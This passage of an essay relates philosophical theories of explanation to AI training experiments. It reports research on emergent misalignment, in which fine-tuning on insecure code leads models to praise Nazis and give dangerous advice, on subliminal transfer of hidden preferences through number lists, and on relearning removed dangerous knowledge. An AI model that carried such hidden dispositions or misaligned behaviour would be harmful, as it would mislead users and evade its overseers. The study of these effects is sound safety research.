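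In Marc Lange's counterexample, someone has stolen a jewel from a safe and the police find one blond hair inside. To put numbers on a simplified version, suppose that the thief is equally likely to be Jones, who is blond, or Smith, who has brown hair. The hair is equally likely to come from the thief or from an earlier visitor, and half of the visitors are blond. The hair then raises the probability that Jones did it from 0.5 to 0.75. Now the police learn that if Jones was the thief, this would explain the blond hair, because the hair came from whoever robbed the safe. This rules out one case in which Jones is guilty, where he robbed the safe but the hair was a visitor's, and Roche and Sober find it odd that it should therefore count against him. Lange (2020), in *What Inference to the Best Explanation Is Not*, answers that it also counts against cases in which he is innocent. In the simplified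 version, it rules out the only remaining case in which Smith did it, so Jones must be the thief.

Roche and Sober can say that the hair's origin provides the evidential support here, as Sally's knowledge about the explosion did in her case. They accept that a fact about explanation can be evidence when one's other beliefs make it so, but they think this is true of any fact. If people in red vests answered questions correctly more often than others, a red vest would be evidence that its wearer's answer was right, but that would be no reason to base a theory of inference on red vests. In a 2018 talk abstract, *Why It's Irrelevant Whether Explanatoriness Is Evidentially Irrelevant*, Cabrera argues that inference to the best explanation would remain compatible with Bayesian probability even if Roche and Sober were right.

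Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, agrees that explanations count as evidence only with the help of other beliefs. But he argues that they can still count in themselves, because the inference about Joe already relies on explanatory beliefs. The sample tells you something about Joe only if you assume that whatever leads people in the sample to smoke also affects him. If Joe were an extraterrestrial, you would expect his reasons for smoking or not smoking to be entirely different, and the 70 per cent would be no guide. Using other developers' models to judge a new one requires the same kind of assumption. If flattery in the earlier models came from their raters, but the new model learned without raters, the earlier frequencies are a poor guide to it, however many models they cover.

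## What training experiments show about the disputed points

Developers can test how far findings about one model apply to another by training several models in the same way, or in ways that differ in one respect, and comparing the results. Most such experiments date from 2025 and 2026. They bear on three points on which views about explanation differ: whether one training recipe produces the same behaviour through different weights, whether the route through training matters, and whether changing the training is more reliable than changing the finished weights.

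None of these experiments refutes screening off. Wherever different training histories led to different behaviour, they had also produced different weights. Refuting it would require two identical sets of weights with different histories that, given the same prompt and run on the same code, produced replies that differed by more than random sampling could explain.

### One recipe, many seeds

If many runs of one recipe produce the same behaviour but different files, proportionality favours explaining the behaviour by the recipe, or by an internal property that all the files share, rather than by any one file, as it did for the 200 models. Salmon's early model also ignores the differences between the files, but it excludes the recipe once the shared property is found. On Lewis's account, the recipe is part of the explanation either way.

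In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers (the design behind most current language models) on sequences from a simple random process, each with a different random seed. All three came close to the best possible accuracy. The similarity between their weights was nearly zero, on a scale where 1 means the weights point in the same direction. But each network had a small core, occupying 3 of the 64 dimensions in which it represented its input. Removing the core reduced accuracy to chance, while keeping only the core left accuracy unchanged. The three cores pointed in almost unrelated directions, yet they matched nearly perfectly after a change of coordinates.

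In another of Schiffman's experiments, three networks trained from different random seeds learned to add numbers as on a clock face with 53 hours. All three treated addition as rotation, but they used different sets of rotations. So whether the networks learned the same method depends on how much detail we include when describing it.

A near-zero similarity between two networks' weights also exaggerates how different the networks are. Swapping two units in a layer and adjusting the weights around them doesn't change what the network computes, so two networks could work identically and still have weights that look unrelated. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) similarly argues that networks trained from two random seeds learn to detect the same patterns, in the sense that a rotation lines up the two sets.

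Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, avoided this problem by comparing what attention heads do. These are the parts of a network that control which earlier words it draws on. They trained 26 designs repeatedly, 50 times each for the smaller ones and 5 times for those with 12 layers, and searched for each head's closest counterpart in the other runs. In one eight-layer design, the average match was perfect in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The running total that all the layers add to was much more stable than the heads. Matches also improved substantially with weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, so the training recipe affects how similar the runs are as well as what they learn.

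Behaviour can also vary with the seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models from Pythia, a family of small public language models, using five seeds at each of five sizes. Models trained from different seeds became more alike while learning how common each word is, less alike as they began to use context, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, but the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. On rare words, the models disagreed more at the end of training than before it started.

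*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) mentions a Pythia run with 410 million weights in which learning broke down, although other seeds learned normally. The recipe can't explain the difference. The same paper compares runs that supposedly differ only in their starting weights and finds them highly consistent. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that the public Pythia models released for this purpose did not have different starting weights. If the comparison used those models, it shows nothing about the effect of starting weights.

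These results favour proportionality over citing exact weights, at least for common behaviour. It is less clear whether they favour the recipe or a shared internal property. Schiffman also studied six published language models from four families, with between 124 million and 32 billion weights and different training data. In all six, a single direction in the intermediate numbers controlled whether a verb was singular or plural, and reversing it made the models use the wrong form. This direction resembles property F in the 200 models, because it is general and an experimenter can change it. But a broad description of the recipe, such as "trained on a great deal of English", also fits all six models.

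Separating the two explanations would require training many seeds with a recipe that produces a behaviour only sometimes. An internal property that identified the exceptions, and produced the behaviour when installed, would be the better explanation. Schiffman's experiment couldn't test this because all three seeds learned the task.

### The order of the training data

An equilibrium explanation leaves out the route a network took to its present state, on the ground that other routes would have led there too. It therefore predicts that changing the starting point or the order of the data, while keeping the rest of the training recipe the same, would lead to the same state. Testing this prediction wouldn't settle whether Salmon is right to leave the route out once the weights are known, or Lewis is right to always include it, because neither view depends on the result.

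*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares Pythia models trained on the same texts, either in random order or in one of three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same sequence of phases. The order of the texts affected how long the phases lasted and some measures of stability, but these effects shrank in larger models. Sorting by difficulty also changed when each kind of text appeared in training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of that timing. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), four training runs of a small model with different random seeds produced the same large-scale internal structure, although one part of it developed differently in two of the runs.

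The order nonetheless leaves a mark on the weights. *Commutator Memory* (2026) gives a formula for it. Suppose that a network with weights θ takes one small step of size η on data A and another on data B. Let g be the slope of the error on each dataset, and H the rate at which that slope changes as the weights move. The step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A, which changes the slope for the next step from g_B to about g_B − ηH_B g_A. In the opposite order, the step on B changes the slope for A. When we subtract one result from the other, the shared terms cancel:

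θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Suppose a single weight starts at 0, the errors are (w − 3)² for A and (w + 1)² for B, and η = 0.1. One training step on A and then one on B gives 0.28, while the reverse order gives 0.44. The difference is −0.16, as the formula predicts, and each order leaves the weight closer to the target of the later dataset than the other order does. If both runs then train on a third dataset with the error (w − 1)², the gap shrinks by a fifth at every step and is less than 0.02 after ten steps.

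In four real language models, the researchers used the formula to tell which of two trained models had seen the data in which order. They were right in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. As in the one-weight example, the effect of data order faded with further training. These studies lend some support to equilibrium explanations of broad abilities in large models, but only as approximations. For a particular behaviour, the decisive experiment would be to train many models on the same data in different orders and test them on both ordinary and unusual prompts.

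### The same code for a different reason

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming requests. In one dataset, the answers contained security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and weren't told about. The resulting models wrote insecure code, but they also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. It didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure answers when the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

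The answers in the two insecure datasets were identical, so the difference in the models came from the requests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Conditional misalignment*. On the original test questions, GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version almost never gave misaligned answers. When they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing class materials, the rate rose to 7.1 per cent, averaged over seven seeds. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. In GPT-4o the effect was hardly visible, at 0.3 per cent. The harmless purpose therefore made the bad behaviour rarer, but in GPT-4.1 some of it remained and appeared when prompts resembled the training data.

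In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) placed the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and left it out when they tested the models. Broad misalignment fell sharply in all three of their settings, but the models still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code. An instruction describing the flaws in the code also worked, while a similarly worded one that didn't mention them had no such effect. The effect therefore depended on the instruction's content, and comparisons like this can identify which part of a training history is relevant.

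Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behavior. In another test, they first taught a model that "Alice" answers in capital letters and "Bob" in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked after this training but not before it. What a model learns from a dataset can therefore depend on what it has already learned.

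The framing experiments alone don't refute the claim that the path doesn't matter. A new framing changes the data, and so the recipe. In the one-weight example, this would mean replacing the error (w − 3)² with a different one, whereas a change of path would keep the error and start the weight at a different value. An equilibrium explanation of a misaligned model could cite the framing and be consistent with all these results.

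Dubiński and colleagues also come closer to testing the effect of the training path. They trained GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The resulting models passed the standard test, but when a prompt asked for answers as code, 0.41 per cent of their answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Models trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data, with 20 per cent insecure code, gave misaligned answers to the same prompt 22.3 per cent of the time. The amounts of data and some settings also differed, so the order may not account for the whole gap.

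In another of their experiments, they trained ten GPT-4.1 models with different seeds on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, adding an instruction intended to stop the models from adopting his identity in general. The instruction failed for one seed. The other nine models usually gave a normal name when asked without a system prompt, but with the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90 per cent of the time. A training recipe can thus have a stable effect on ordinary prompts while its effect on untested prompts varies greatly with the seed.

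*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier research in which models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful data developed a shared internal representation of general misalignment. The researchers argued that training settles on this broad solution because it is more stable than a narrow one. If they are right, this representation would explain the misalignment in all these models better than any one dataset, for the same reason that red explains the pecking better than scarlet.

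### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect that seems to depend on the weights training starts from. They gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a liking for cats, and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on what remained. The student often came to prefer cats as well. This *subliminal learning* worked when the teacher and student came from the same original model, but generally failed otherwise. Their theoretical explanation was that training on a teacher's output moves a student towards the teacher if both began with the same weights.

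If that is right, the same numbers produce a preference for cats from one starting point but not another, so the starting point belongs in the explanation. Other researchers have found the same contrast. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained only on ordinary instructions answered by a teacher that counted letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy. The student gained 16.8 percentage points at counting letters, and a variant gained 32.5 points. A control student with the same prompts, settings and seed, but with answers from the original model, gained nothing. A student from a different base model also learned nothing about counting. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models for three animals, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is required.

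Tang and colleagues tested this requirement by varying the starting weights separately from the data. They used small Pythia and OLMo models and counted how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

| What teacher and student had in common before fine-tuning | Pythia: students above every control | Pythia: median gain among them | OLMo: students above every control | OLMo: median gain among them |
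|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

For Pythia, "data" means the order of the texts, and for OLMo it means the collection of texts. In every row, more students beat the controls than chance would explain, so transfer doesn't require shared starting weights. But the effect was much stronger when teacher and student were the same model. In Pythia, sharing the starting weights helped more than sharing the order of the texts, but in OLMo it helped no more than sharing the collection of texts. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often needed long training that also damaged the students' language, so these figures may not apply to commercial models.

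How much a common origin helps also depends on the training method. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that came from the same model as their teacher when the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word.

They also tested which feature of the numbers transmitted the preference. They counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then had the original model write lists in which every number was drawn at random with those frequencies. These lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. For Pythia, then, a table of frequencies is often a more proportional cause than the teacher's actual lists. The lists also screen off the teacher's preference, because the student would have learned the same thing from identical lists produced by chance.

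Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are more sceptical of the whole effect. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights while the original ones stay fixed. They found that transfer was strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student chose wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9 per cent with an empty one. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't essential, but the effect is fragile.

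Where the effect occurs, it can be detected in the student's weights. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the hidden preference of nearly every student from the weights alone, including preferences that didn't appear in the images the students helped to generate. The training path helps explain these preferences, because the same data can have very different effects from different starting points. An equilibrium explanation may still account for other features of the same models, such as their grammar.

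### Changing the training or changing the weights

One could argue on Brandon's behalf that nearer causes explain better because they have greater influence. If so, changing the weights should control behaviour at least as well as changing the training. Sober's pluralism implies no general prediction, since the better cause to cite depends on the purpose. If we should cite stable causes, the better one to cite is whichever can still be changed to control behaviour when conditions vary.

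Researchers have compared two ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. They can change its training history by removing the relevant texts and training from scratch, or they can train it normally and suppress the knowledge afterwards, which they call *unlearning*. A common test is to fine-tune the model on the forbidden subject and measure how quickly the knowledge returns.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated with the unlearning method RMU returned to the level of an unfiltered model within 50 steps of further training, while a model trained without the texts that a strict filter removed needed 350. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found that filtering lasted better than RMU, by a margin that depended on the filtering method and grew with model size. In models with 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 1.5 times as much text to undo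 the removal of whole documents as to undo RMU, and 13 times as much to undo the removal of individual words and word fragments.

Filtering a subject out of the training data isn't always the strongest protection against a model learning it later. *DETER* (2026) describes models trained on filtered data with a method that also suppressed whatever they were still learning about the subject. These models were substantially harder to teach the subject afterwards than models that had only been trained on filtered data or had undergone unlearning.

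Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested an idealised form of unlearning. They took a model that had learned certain knowledge and trained it to imitate one that had never learned it. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the knowledge back. Two models can therefore give similar replies but respond very differently to further training. Someone who has seen only the replies would predict this difference better if they knew how each model was trained. The weights still screen off the training history, because further training starts from the weights, and these differ between the two models.

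Lee and colleagues then found that the protection lasted much longer if, after unlearning, they distilled the treated model into another network. In tests on artificial language and arithmetic, their strongest version was as robust as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 per cent as much computation as retraining and required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data. So the advantage of filtering doesn't depend on changing the earliest part of the training history.

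These comparisons don't fully separate changing a model's history from changing its weights, because unlearning methods such as RMU also work by further training, which adds to the history. Methods that edit particular weights directly are a purer case of changing the weights. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared five such methods with four unlearning methods. Two of the editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, damaged the model's other knowledge so badly that it was unusable, while WISE and AlphaEdit performed well in every setting. Two of the unlearning methods also made the model unusable. The comparison didn't include retraining, so it can't show whether the best edits are as reliable as filtering the data.

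A direct test would remove the same facts from copies of one model design by filtering the data and retraining, by unlearning and by editing. It would then check every copy for lost abilities, on unusual prompts and after further fine-tuning. The present results favour filtering for an engineer who wants a lasting change, which supports Sober's view that a remote cause can be the more useful one to cite. They don't show that the history has more influence than the weights, because retraining also produces a file of weights. Changing the old model's weights by copying that file over them works exactly as well, but engineers have no way to find the right weights without the training.
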